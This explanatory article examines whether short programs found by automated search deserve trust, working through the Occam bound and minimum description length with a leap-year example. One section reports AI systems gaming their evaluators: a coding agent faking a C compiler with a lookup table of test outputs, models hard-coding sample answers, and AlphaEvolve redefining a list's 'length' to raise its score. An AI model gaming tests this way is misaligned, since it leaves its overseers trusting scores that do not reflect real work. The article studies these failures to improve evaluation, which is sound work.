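# Should shorter solutions found by automated search be trusted more?

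## What is being searched for, and what would trusting the result mean?

In automated search, a computer looks for a program, circuit or mathematical model by proposing many candidates, scoring them and building on the best. It repeats these steps until it finds a satisfactory solution or the budget runs out. Automated search suits problems where a good solution is hard to write down but easy to check.

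Methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, alters them at random and splices parts of one into another. In code evolution, a large language model makes the changes. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), all such systems share a loop in which the model reads one program and proposes a targeted edit, or reads several and combines their ideas. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, works on a single candidate. It repeatedly shifts the candidate's numerical parameters in the direction that lowers its error on the training examples, so proposing and selecting happen in one step.

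Automated search can produce very good results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, a code-evolution system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several. But a single run can leave behind tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Nobody reads all of them, so people go by the score, and when several candidates score well, they look for another reason to prefer one, often brevity. One of the mathematicians let a run continue past a promising result to see "whether simpler ones might emerge". The usual justification for preferring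 a short program is that it has no room to memorize its tests, so if it passes them it has presumably captured the pattern behind them.

Judging that argument requires knowing what the score measures. The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate into a score: the test cases, the scoring rule and the conditions under which the test runs. The definition needs to be this broad because changing any part of the setup may change which program wins. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an AlphaEvolve project in algebraic geometry, argues that an evolved function's meaning depends on its test set, its input features, the penalties and tie-breakers in its score, and the stopping rule.

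The intended task is what the people running the search want solved, and the search has access to it only through the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to design an evaluator whose scores reflect the intended mathematics and to supply the argument that extends a result from a finite set of tests to a general statement. Either step can go wrong. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for every whole number n, they scored programs on a range of values of n and hoped that the highest-scoring program would work for the rest.

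Description length is the number of bits needed to state a solution in a language fixed in advance. If the language is plain Python text at eight bits a character, the description length is eight times the character count, so counting characters is enough for the example that follows.

### A search for a leap-year rule

Suppose someone wants a program that takes a year `y` and reports whether it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be. The evaluator tests each candidate program on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, of which 49 are leap years, and counts the right answers. Now suppose a search finds four candidates, and a second, carelessly designed checker also tests them, but only on the 49 leap years.

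| Candidate | Characters | Right, all years 1901–2099 | Right, leap years only | Errors, 1901–2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `y in[1904,1908,...,2096]`, with all 49 years written out | 250 | 199 of 199 | 49 of 49 | 48 |
| `y%4==0 and(y%100!=0 or y%400==0)` | 32 | 199 of 199 | 49 of 49 | 0 |
| `y%4==0` | 6 | 199 of 199 | 49 of 49 | 3 |
| `True` | 4 | 49 of 199 | 49 of 49 | 303 |

The last column covers a full 400-year calendar cycle, which contains 97 leap years. The lookup table misses the 48 leap years after 2099. The divisibility test `y%4==0` wrongly accepts 2100, 2200 and 2300. `True` accepts every year, so it is wrong on all 303 common years.

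Choosing the shortest candidate with full marks from the proper checker rightly eliminates the table, but it also eliminates the correct rule. The only century year between 1901 and 2099 is 2000, which is a leap year although most century years are not, so the 26 extra characters in the full rule make no difference that the tests can detect. The result is much worse with the careless checker, which gives all four candidates full marks, because the shortest one has 303 errors.

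The six-character rule has a long history outside the example. The comp.lang.c FAQ's *Question 20.32* gives the full rule but describes divisibility by 4 as "accurate, if less than robust" if 2000 is the only century year involved. Devine (1986), in *Calendar Functions (simpler leap year calculation)*, called the full rule overkill for anyone who did not expect their code to survive until 2100. Devine also offered a still shorter macro, but it omits the comparison with zero and so gives the wrong answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, an error that any test would have caught. STMicroelectronics built the short rule into its clock chips. Sams (2015), in *Managing century information using serial real-time clocks and TIMEKEEPER® NVRAMs*, explains that the chips insert a 29 February in every multiple of 4 and that the customer's software has to correct the date in 2100 and 2200.

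These people need not all be mistaken. `y%4==0` does the intended task for a device that will be scrapped by 2060, and with less code than the full rule. In a calendar library, the same test is a bug, because it wrongly makes 2100 a leap year. The program and its score are the same in both cases, and only the intended use differs.

### Three things trust could mean

Trusting a search result means, at a minimum, expecting its score to hold on fresh tests of the same kind. Testing all 199 years leaves no fresh tests, so suppose the search uses only 100 of them, drawn at random, and the other 99 are held out. A lookup table made from the sample would list about 25 leap years and miss the 24 or so in the held-out set, so its score would fall from 100% on the sample to about 75% on the held-out years. The score of `y%4==0` would stay at 100%. The proof that short programs rarely pass a random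 sample of tests by luck supports this kind of trust.

One might also expect the score to hold under different conditions, such as later centuries, other machines or stranger inputs. Here `y%4==0` fails, though for only three of the 201 years from 2100 to 2300. A program found by a real search also fails, but much later. In *A leap year check in three instructions*, Hüffner (2025) wanted a very fast leap-year check and was willing to give up correctness for remote years. He fixed the form of the program, which multiplies the year by one constant, masks the product with another and compares the result with a third. He then used a constraint solver to find the constants, which total 96 bits. At first he required correct answers only for the years 0 to 400. By extending the range, he found constants that work from year 0 to year 102,499. The check fails in 102,500 because a rounding error that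 grows with the year reaches the bits used in the comparison. Hüffner worked out this mechanism afterwards, so he could say exactly where the program stops working and why. Someone who had only the constants and a perfect score on the first few thousand years would have had no reason to suspect a limit.

The most demanding expectation is that the solution does the intended task, and this does not follow from the other two. The careless checker still gives `True` full marks on leap years from the nineteenth century or the thirtieth. The program's score holds on fresh tests and under different conditions, but the program is useless. The fault is in what the checker counts, so testing other years with the same checker will never reveal it.

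*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a neural network might learn in a similar way, as a set of nested groups. Some rules solve the training data, and some of those also solve new data from the same source. Of these, only the intended solution still works when the data are systematically different. The paper calls the rules that fail at this last stage shortcuts. In its demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures laid out the same way but no better than chance when the shapes moved. The scheme fits `y%4==0` well, but it has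 no place for `True` because it assumes that the answer key is right, which is one of the things in doubt with automated search.

### Overfitting the tests and exploiting the evaluator

A good score can be misleading in two ways. A candidate overfits the tests if it scores well because of accidents of the particular cases drawn, so its score falls on fresh cases of the same kind. It exploits the evaluator if it scores well because of a systematic gap between the evaluator and the intended task, in which case its score stays high on fresh cases. The table built from 100 sampled years overfits. `True` exploits a gap in the scoring rule, and `y%4==0` exploits a gap in the range of years if the intended task was the whole Gregorian calendar. Exploiting the evaluator doesn't require intent, because the search keeps any program that scores well, including one that fits a gap by chance.

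Fresh tests are good at exposing memorized answers. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs that a trained model wrote for competitive programming problems. Sixty contained a cheat. Of these, 56 had the sample inputs and outputs written into the code, and four gave a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Fifty-nine of the sixty failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a proper algorithm.

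Selection can produce overfitting even when no candidate has stored anything in a table. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*) looked at searches for scaffolds, which are arrangements of language-model calls, used here to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The answers vary from run to run, and the searches had scored each scaffold on only a few runs. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the same questions, accuracy was lower than first reported. When a noisy evaluator scores dozens of candidates, the highest score owes a good deal to luck as well as to any merit.

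This sort of checking doesn't catch exploits, because their scores don't depend on luck. One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had raised its score by creating a new type of list and changing what "length" meant for it. Running that program again would have produced the same high score. Participants in the study worried about systematic errors, and separately about whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

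The literature does not always distinguish exploiting an evaluator from memorizing its tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking, the common name for exploiting an evaluator, as any gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests, which includes plain memorizing. In its most striking case, a coding agent asked to build a C compiler ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table and wrote a program that looks them up. This program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search selected the lookup program instead.

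A preference for short programs would have favored the fake compiler, which had 2,900 lines, over the real one, which had 7,900. A table is long only in comparison with the rule it replaces. The rule for leap years is very short, but the rules of C are not, and SpecBench tasks have only 59 visible tests on average. The argument for brevity is that a table has to grow with the number of tests, so with enough test programs the table would have become longer than the compiler. But an exploit does not have to grow, since `True` is four characters whether the careless checker holds 49 leap years or 49 million.

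Some practitioners already treat overfitting and reward hacking differently. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried code evolution on ten problems in computer systems research. To protect against overfitting, they recommend varied test sets, a separate validation set, and a penalty on lines of code to discourage hard-coded answers. Against reward hacking, they recommend adversarial tests, a score that combines several signals, and limits on which parts of the program the model may edit. They also favor small edits to prevent reward hacking, but these limit how far a program can move from its parent in one step, and they do not suggest penalizing total length for this purpose.

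## Why would a short program that passes its tests be right?

The usual argument for brevity is that a short program has no room to memorize its tests. The Occam bound makes this argument exact. It is a theorem that limits how often a program that passed all its tests can fail on new ones of the same kind. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) proved the original version. The proof takes little more than counting, and Kearns and Vazirani (1994) explain it in a textbook chapter of the same name.

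### Counting the programs

A program that gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases passes one randomly chosen test with probability 0.95 and 100 independent ones with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So if somebody writes a program before seeing any tests and it then passes all 100, its error rate is probably below 5%.

An automated search, by contrast, tries many programs. Out of a million programs that are each wrong in 5% of cases, about 5,900 will pass all 100 tests by luck. A perfect score is good evidence only if there are so few bad programs that probably none of them would pass by luck.

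There are few short programs. A program of exactly k bits is a string of k zeros and ones, and there are 2^k such strings. Adding up the lengths from 0 to k gives 2^(k+1) − 1, so there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits. Most of these strings won't run, but including them in the count does no harm here.

Now call a program bad if it errs on more than a fraction e of cases. Each bad program passes m independent tests with probability at most (1 − e)^m. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, even when the things are related (two programs may be different spellings of the same rule, for example). So the probability that any bad program of at most k bits passes all m tests is less than

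2^(k+1) × (1 − e)^m

Each extra bit doubles the first factor, and each extra test shrinks the second. To keep the product down to some acceptable chance of failure d, solve for m:

m ≥ [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/d)] / [−ln(1 − e)]

With e at 5% and d at 1%, a length limit of 100 bits requires 1,455 tests, and a limit of 1,000 bits requires 13,617. Each extra bit adds about 13.5 tests, so an eight-bit character adds 108. Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million takes only 180 more tests, whatever the length. Tolerating errors in only 1% of cases instead of 5% has a larger effect, raising the requirement for 100 bits from 1,455 tests to 7,424.

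These numbers are large for small programs, since 100 bits is only twelve characters of text. A program with a thousand lines of 40 characters would need more than four million tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, suggest measuring a C++ program by its size after compression, which somewhat reduces the number of tests needed. The coding tasks in SpecBench have 59 visible tests on average, but even a single program chosen in advance needs 90 tests for the 5% guarantee. With 59 tests, the bound cannot rule out an error rate of 50% for programs longer than 51 bits, or about six characters. It therefore cannot help in choosing between the real C compiler and the fake one.

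### Why the size of the search drops out

The formula doesn't need a term for the number of candidates the search tried, because the bound already counts every program up to the length limit, including those the search never reached.

The 99% is a probability about the draw of the tests. In at least 99 draws out of 100, every bad program of at most k bits fails at least one test. After such a draw, no search can find a bad short program with a perfect score, because none exists. The guarantee holds however long the search runs and in whatever order it tries candidates, even if it uses earlier scores to choose the next one.

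Counting only the candidates that the search tried can give a much stronger guarantee, but the test scores must not influence which candidates are written. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, had a language model write up to five programs after reading 100 labeled examples, and then picked the one with the fewest errors on another 100. Their guarantee includes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and does not depend on program length. The guarantee holds because the model never sees the second set of examples or the scores on it. In code evolution, the scores usually influence the next generation of programs. Counting candidates would then mean including every program that the search might have written if the scores had been different, whereas a length limit already covers those programs.

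The drawback is that the bound requires extra tests to cover a vast number of programs that no search could examine. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that trying every program of up to 1,000 bits would take at least 2^1000 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. The number of tests needed is still only in the thousands, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of programs.

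### A separate bound for each program

The argument so far requires someone to choose the limit k before the search begins. If they allow 1,000 bits and the search returns a 48-bit program, the guarantee is no stronger than it would be for a 1,000-bit program. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, give a version that avoids this by dividing the acceptable chance of failure among all possible programs, with larger shares for shorter ones.

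To keep the shares from adding up to more than the whole, the language has to be a prefix code, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. Plain Python text isn't one. The leap-year rule `y%4==0` is the beginning of `y%4==0 and(y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`, so someone reading from the left can't tell whether the program has ended. Adding a special character to the end of every program solves the problem but adds eight bits to each.

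Each L-bit program gets a share of 2^−L. If the programs form a prefix code, their shares add up to at most 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Shalev-Shwartz proves it by imagining a fair coin tossed repeatedly, with heads recorded as 0 and tails as 1, until the sequence spells a complete program. The tosses produce any particular L-bit program with probability 2^−L. Each run of tosses can produce at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

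The rest is the same argument as before. Allow each program a chance of d × 2^−L of passing all m tests although its error rate is above its own limit. These chances add up to at most d. Solving for the limit, and rounding up slightly for the sake of a simpler formula, gives

error ≤ [L ln 2 + ln(1/d)] / m

With probability at least 1 − d, this holds simultaneously for every program that passes all the tests, with each program's limit based on its length. Here are the limits for the leap-year programs if the tester draws years at random from 1901 to 2099, allows repeats, and sets d at 1%.

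| Candidate | Bits, with end mark | Highest possible error after 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y%4==0` | 56 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| `y%4==0 and(y%100!=0 or y%400==0)` | 264 | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Table of all 49 leap years | 2,008 | no limit | 14.0% |

All three programs are right about every year in this range, and their limits differ only because their lengths do. A long program lacks the theorem's guarantee, but it may still be right, and fresh tests can provide a guarantee instead. If somebody draws 90 new tests after the search has finished and the table passes them all, the 5% guarantee applies to the table despite its length.

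Singhal and colleagues' experiments include long solutions that failed and one that did not. They computed a bound of this type for tasks with 100,000 training examples. In one task, the label depends on ten unknown positions in a string of bits. A compact program that fits all the examples has a guaranteed accuracy of at least 99.5%. A small neural network, BLOOM-75M, also fitted all the examples, but on new 100-bit strings it was right only 50.7% of the time, about as often as a coin. Yet on another task, based on a cellular automaton, the same type of network was right about 99.9% of new 20-bit strings. It had no guarantee from its length and did very well anyway. (At 25 bits it fell back to chance.)

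The formula also makes precise the idea that a short program has no room to memorize the answers. A program with as many bits as there were tests gets a limit above 50%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. Kearns and Vazirani calculate that a lookup table needs n + 1 bits per example if each input has n bits, so it always has more bits than there are examples. A program with far fewer bits than tests can't be storing the answers one by one, so if it passes, it has probably found some regularity in them.

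The argument so far assumes that the program passes every test and that the tests' expected outputs are correct. Sakakibara notes in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* that the early results depended strongly on error-free examples. Shalev-Shwartz's version also covers programs that fail some tests, but with a wider margin. For a 56-bit program and 1,000 tests, the true error rate could be about 15 percentage points above the measured one. Minimum description length builds on this by allowing a shorter length to make up for a few errors.

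### What Blumer and colleagues set out to prove

Leslie Valiant had proposed a definition of learning from examples that requires an algorithm to find, in a reasonable time, a rule that is probably approximately correct. An obvious strategy was to look for the shortest rule that fits the examples, but for some kinds of rule this is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in all cases. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, this is why Blumer and his co-authors did not require the shortest rule in their 1987 paper. They proved that a fast method for finding a fairly short rule that fits the examples is enough for learning in Valiant's sense.

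A "fairly short" rule can be much longer than the shortest correct one. It may even get longer as the number of examples grows, provided that it grows more slowly than they do. Suppose the shortest correct program has 100 bits and the search returns one of 100,000 bits. If that program passes a million tests, its error is still at most 7%. So the theorem requires a program to be much shorter than the data, but not to be the shortest possible. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), by the same four authors, restates the result as a link between data compression and learning.

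Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that the original paper built on a 1978 analysis by Judea Pearl, who wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". For Pearl, it was enough to restrict the set of candidates, and brevity was only one way to do that. The original paper was likewise not meant to prove that the world is simple, or that a simple rule is more likely to be true than a complicated one. Some of its passages read that way, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard them as rhetoric.

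### What the guarantee depends on

The proof adds up probabilities over a list of programs whose lengths are settled before anyone sees the tests. If the lengths are settled afterwards, the formula can fail. For example, suppose a tester draws 100 years at random from 1901 to 2099, and someone then invents a language in which the letter `A` stands for a program that is right about those years and wrong about all the others. With its end mark, `A` is 16 bits long, so the formula would limit its error to 16%. Its actual error is about 60%, because 100 draws with repeats allowed leave out about 120 of the 199 years. A short program that calls a library function or reads a data file can have the same defect if someone wrote the function or file after seeing the tests, so the program's length has to include any such function or file.

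Program length can be measured in any language, as long as the language is chosen before seeing the tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this choice "a weak form of committing to a hypothesis", since it spreads the commitment over many programs instead of one.

The tests must also be independent. Multiplying 0.95 by itself 100 times makes sense only if each test is a new chance to detect an error. Suppose the tester draws one year at random and runs a thousand tests on it, using different dates or different ways of writing the year. The program `False`, which classifies every year as a common year, passes all thousand tests whenever the year drawn is a common one, which happens three times in four. The formula would limit the program's error to 3.8%, but its real error is 25%, because the thousand tests all repeat the same check. Test suites with many near-duplicates have a milder form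 of this weakness.

Even when tests are drawn independently, the theorem bounds a program's error only on the distribution of cases they were drawn from. If the tests for `y%4==0` come from the years 1901 to 2099, the bound holds for that range but doesn't cover 2100, which had no chance of being drawn. Similarly, if mathematicians want a construction that works for every whole number n, the bound doesn't extend beyond the range they drew from, however many values they try.

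Even tests drawn from the whole calendar can easily miss an error. Over the 400 years from 1901 to 2300, `y%4==0` is wrong three times, an error rate of 0.75%, so it has a 47% chance of passing 100 random tests from that period. The guarantee would still be correct, since it allows much more error than that. But it limits only the average error, and here all the errors fall on century years. A low average doesn't help someone whose software has to work in 2100. If some cases matter more than others, the tester has to draw them more often.

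Finally, the score has to measure the intended task, because "error" in the formula means failing the evaluator's test. `True` is wrong for about three in four years, but it never fails the careless checker, which tests only leap years. `True` has 40 bits, including its end mark, so the formula limits its error on this checker to 3.2% after 1,000 tests and 0.03% after 100,000. Both limits are correct, and they are tighter than those for the other three candidates because `True` is the shortest.

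## How does minimum description length trade brevity against errors?

A search often ends in a choice between a short program that fails a few tests and a longer one that passes them all. Minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for making that choice. It measures both length and errors in bits and adds them up. The rule goes back to Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), where he chose the time-series model that would let him write down the observed numbers in the fewest digits.

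### A message in two parts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain MDL as a problem of communication. Alice and Bob both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they are yes-or-no answers, she could simply send one bit for each. Or she could send a program that computes most of the answers, followed by a list of corrections. The length of that message is

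total = L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the description length of the hypothesis H (here, the program) and L(D | H) is the number of bits it takes to state the data D to someone who already has H. MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total.

Some hypotheses give probabilities instead of definite answers. An outcome with probability p then takes log2(1/p) bits to encode, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. A hypothesis makes the second part of the message short by giving high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred.

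### The leap-year rules in bits

With their end marks, `y%4==0` takes 56 bits and the full rule takes 264, a difference of 208.

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob which of the 400 years from 1901 to 2300 are leap years. If she sends `y%4==0`, she has to correct it for 2100, 2200 and 2300. Identifying one year out of 400 takes log2(400), or about 8.6 bits, so the three corrections take about 26 bits. (She also has to say how many corrections will follow, but that takes the same number of bits for every program.) Over a longer period she needs more corrections, and each takes slightly more bits.

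| Years covered, from 1901 | Errors of `y%4==0` | Bits to list them | Total for `y%4==0` | Total for the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 26 | 82 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 164 | 220 | 264 |
| 4,000 | 30 | 359 | 415 | 264 |

With 400 years of data, MDL selects the wrong rule. The full rule explains all three exceptions in the data, but listing them takes less space than adding the condition that explains them. Bob gets the right answer for every year up to 2300, but if he keeps using the program he will get 2500 wrong. The extra condition adds to the description's length only once, while the wrong rule needs another correction for each new exception. MDL switches to the full rule when the data reach the year 4500, the nineteenth exception.

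Alice could save bits by ignoring the order of the corrections. That reduces 26 bits to 23 and 359 to 251, and MDL still selects the same rules. Even with this shorter list, the four-character program `True` needs 315 bits to correct its 303 errors in the first 400 years. Its total is 355 bits, so the shortest of the three programs has the longest message. MDL selects the program with the shortest total, which is often not the shortest program.

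### Random and systematic errors in the answer key

Now suppose the answer key for the 4,000 years contains 40 random mistakes. No short program can predict where they are, so Alice has to list them one by one, at about 12 bits each. Writing them into the program would take 40 bits each, for a four-digit year and a comma. The full rule with 40 corrections takes 743 bits, while the short rule needs about 70 corrections and takes 894. So MDL still selects the right rule and leaves the random mistakes in the list of exceptions.

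A consistent fault has a very different effect. Suppose the key came from one of the clock chips that treat every multiple of 4 as a leap year. Then `y%4==0` needs no corrections and takes 56 bits, while the correct rule disagrees with the key 30 times and takes 623 bits. More data from the same chip would widen the gap.

In that example the faulty rule is also the shorter one, but a faulty rule can have the shorter total even when the rule itself is longer. Suppose the software behind the key follows the full rule until 2999 and then, because of a bug, classifies every later year as a common year. The correct rule now disagrees with the key in 703 of the 4,000 years, and listing those years takes more than 8,400 bits. Adding `and y<3000` to the program takes ten characters, or 80 bits, and removes all of these disagreements, so the program that reproduces the bug has a far shorter total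 than the correct one.

MDL treats the year-3000 bug and the century exceptions alike, because each is a pattern that takes fewer bits to describe than to list. It can't distinguish a real feature of the calendar from a mistake in the key. A consistent fault stays out of the program only while it is rare. If it affected three answers in 400, listing them would take 26 bits, while adding a condition would take 80. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that memorizing something should be worthwhile only if the data justify it, for example by repeating the same pattern many times. This is a sensible defense against accidents of the sample, but a systematic fault in an evaluator also repeats, so collecting more scores makes the fault more likely to end up in the program.

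### Other ways to charge for the hypothesis

A two-part message requires a way to write hypotheses down. Choosing one is awkward when a hypothesis contains numbers such as 0.3712, because every extra digit improves the fit a little but makes the message longer. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews refined versions that replace the first part.

Normalized maximum likelihood, one form of minimum description length, works with a whole family of hypotheses. The total description length is the length of the data when encoded using the best-fitting member, plus a fixed amount for the family, called its model complexity. Each data set that could have occurred has its own best-fitting member, which gives it some probability, and the model complexity is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. It is zero for a family with a single member and large for a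 family that could have fitted almost anything, even if the family's formula is short. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the complexity grows by roughly half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles.

Another version, prequential coding, has no first part. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. Alice sends the first answer, both train on it, and both use the updated model to predict the second answer. The better the prediction, the fewer bits she needs to send that answer. They repeat this for the remaining answers, and Bob ends up with a fully trained model that Alice never sent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends this version for neural networks because a network's parameter count is a poor guide to its complexity. Yang and colleagues measured how many more bits the prequential message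 takes than the finished model would need for the same answers. In image classifiers, this excess correlated with the error on new images, with correlations above 0.9 on two standard datasets.

The idealized version of this approach allows any program in a general-purpose language. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, and changing the language alters this length by at most a constant. Solomonoff's prior gives each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, like the shares in the Occam bound, and predicts by combining all the programs that fit the data so far. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that this distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. But it is not itself computable, and Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) note that people can only approximate it. MDL is the practical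 substitute, which restricts the language so that the lengths can be computed.

### When more data do not help

In the leap-year example, enough data led MDL to the right rule, but this doesn't always happen. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) presents a problem and proves that both Bayesian methods and a common form of MDL keep selecting a classifier clearly worse than the best one available, however much data they get.

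The problem has an endless list of classifiers, each giving yes-or-no answers. One is good and is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are bad and are wrong, say, 35% of the time. The bad classifiers are right about the 30% of examples that are easy. On each hard example, every bad classifier in effect tosses its own coin.

In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. A particular bad classifier has a 2^−7000 chance of getting all the hard ones right, but the list of bad classifiers is endless, and one of roughly the first 2^7000 probably did. Stating its position in the list takes about 7,000 bits, and it needs no corrections. The good classifier takes very few bits to name, but it made about 2,000 errors, and listing those takes about 7,200 bits even with the more compact kind of list. So MDL selects the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on about 35% of new examples. With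 100,000 examples, both totals are about ten times as large, and a different lucky classifier still has the shorter message. In the worst case that Grünwald and Langford found, the gap between the error rates of the selected classifier and the best one approaches 16 percentage points.

The trouble arises because the message encodes corrections as if errors were equally likely on every example, but here the bad classifiers make all their errors on the hard ones. None of the hypotheses, combined with that assumption, describes the data correctly. If one did, Bayesian inference would eventually settle on it, by a well-known theorem.

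The construction is artificial, and it requires a language in which naming the k-th classifier takes only about log2(k) bits. If names took a few times as many bits, the possible gap would shrink. Grünwald and Langford also concede that the hypotheses people use in practice are of a different kind. But errors commonly cluster in difficult cases.

Using the Occam bound avoids this mistake. After 10,000 examples, a version that allows for errors limits the true error rate to about 49% for the lucky classifier, whose 7,000-bit name is very long, and to about 22% for the good one. Picking the classifier with the lowest limit therefore selects the good one, and Grünwald and Langford proved that this method always approaches the best available error rate as the data grow.

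Several repairs give length more weight relative to errors. Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi had already modified the two-part message and proved that their versions converge. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. When some data points were noisier than others, the standard method chose increasingly complicated models as the sample grew. The proposed remedy, SafeBayes, raises the probability of the data to a power learned from the data. In MDL terms, a power of one half would halve the number of bits counted for each error. The good classifier's corrections would then count as about 3,600 bits, far below the 7,000 needed to specify the rival that fits by luck. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) has since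 worked out the worst possible error with unlimited data for every weight on length and every level of noise.

Weighting length more heavily also has a drawback. If errors count for half as many bits, the 30 exceptions in 4,000 years of the calendar total 180 bits, less than the 208 that the full rule needs to explain them. MDL then goes back to `y%4==0` and needs even more data to reject it.

### Neural networks trained to be short

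People who train neural networks usually discourage complexity with a penalty on the weights, the numbers attached to the network's connections. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Neither measures how much information the weights contain. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits to write as a fraction (1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10). In principle, a network could store its entire training data in the digits of one small weight. A minimum description length (MDL) penalty counts the bits needed to describe the whole network, including its units, connections and weights.

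A group of researchers in Paris and Tel Aviv has tested this on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One of the simplest contains every string of a's followed by the same number of b's. A neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After the first b, the rest of the string is fixed, but predicting where it ends requires an exact count of the a's. The rule generates the training data, so the data contain no wrong answers. The experiments therefore test for overfitting, not for faults in an evaluator.

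Gradient descent can't minimize the MDL score because the score jumps abruptly as weights change. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm instead and compared the results with 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks. For the language of a's and b's, they trained on 500 strings with at most 22 a's and tested on the next 1,001 lengths. The MDL network got every predictable symbol right, and the best standard network got 99.8% right. The test strings have more than 500 b's on average, so a network could miss the end of every string and still score about 99.8%.

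The MDL networks were small enough for the researchers to follow the values through each unit and prove that several work for strings of any length. In the network for a's and b's, one unit's value rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. Another network learned binary addition from 400 pairs of numbers no higher than 20. It got all 62,500 new pairs right, while the best standard network got 79.4% right, and the researchers proved that it adds numbers of any size correctly.

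The genetic algorithm did not always find the best network. For strings of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets, it returned a network with a total of 148,497 bits, while one the researchers built by hand totaled 147,804. The hand-built network was better, and MDL correctly ranked it higher.

In their 2024 paper, Lan and colleagues examined the ranking of networks separately from the search for them. They built a perfect network for the language of a's and b's by hand and trained 3,360 configurations of the same type. The best trained network had seen up to 21 a's in training and worked up to 72. Both the L1 and L2 penalties ranked it above the perfect network. MDL ranked the perfect network first, with a score of about 3,900 against 5,900 for the trained one (lower is better). The hand-built network relies on the weight 127, which takes few bits to write down but adds 16,129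 to the L2 penalty each time it occurs.

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages. They put a perfect network into each starting population and let the genetic algorithm modify it under different penalties. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's test score was worse than the best possible score. (The slightly negative figure is possible because the test set is finite.)

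| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Nested parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Nested parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best in every row, but the first two rows test long strings only weakly because the score weights each string by how often the rule produces it. The networks are also tiny, at a few hundred bits, and each search ran for up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores.

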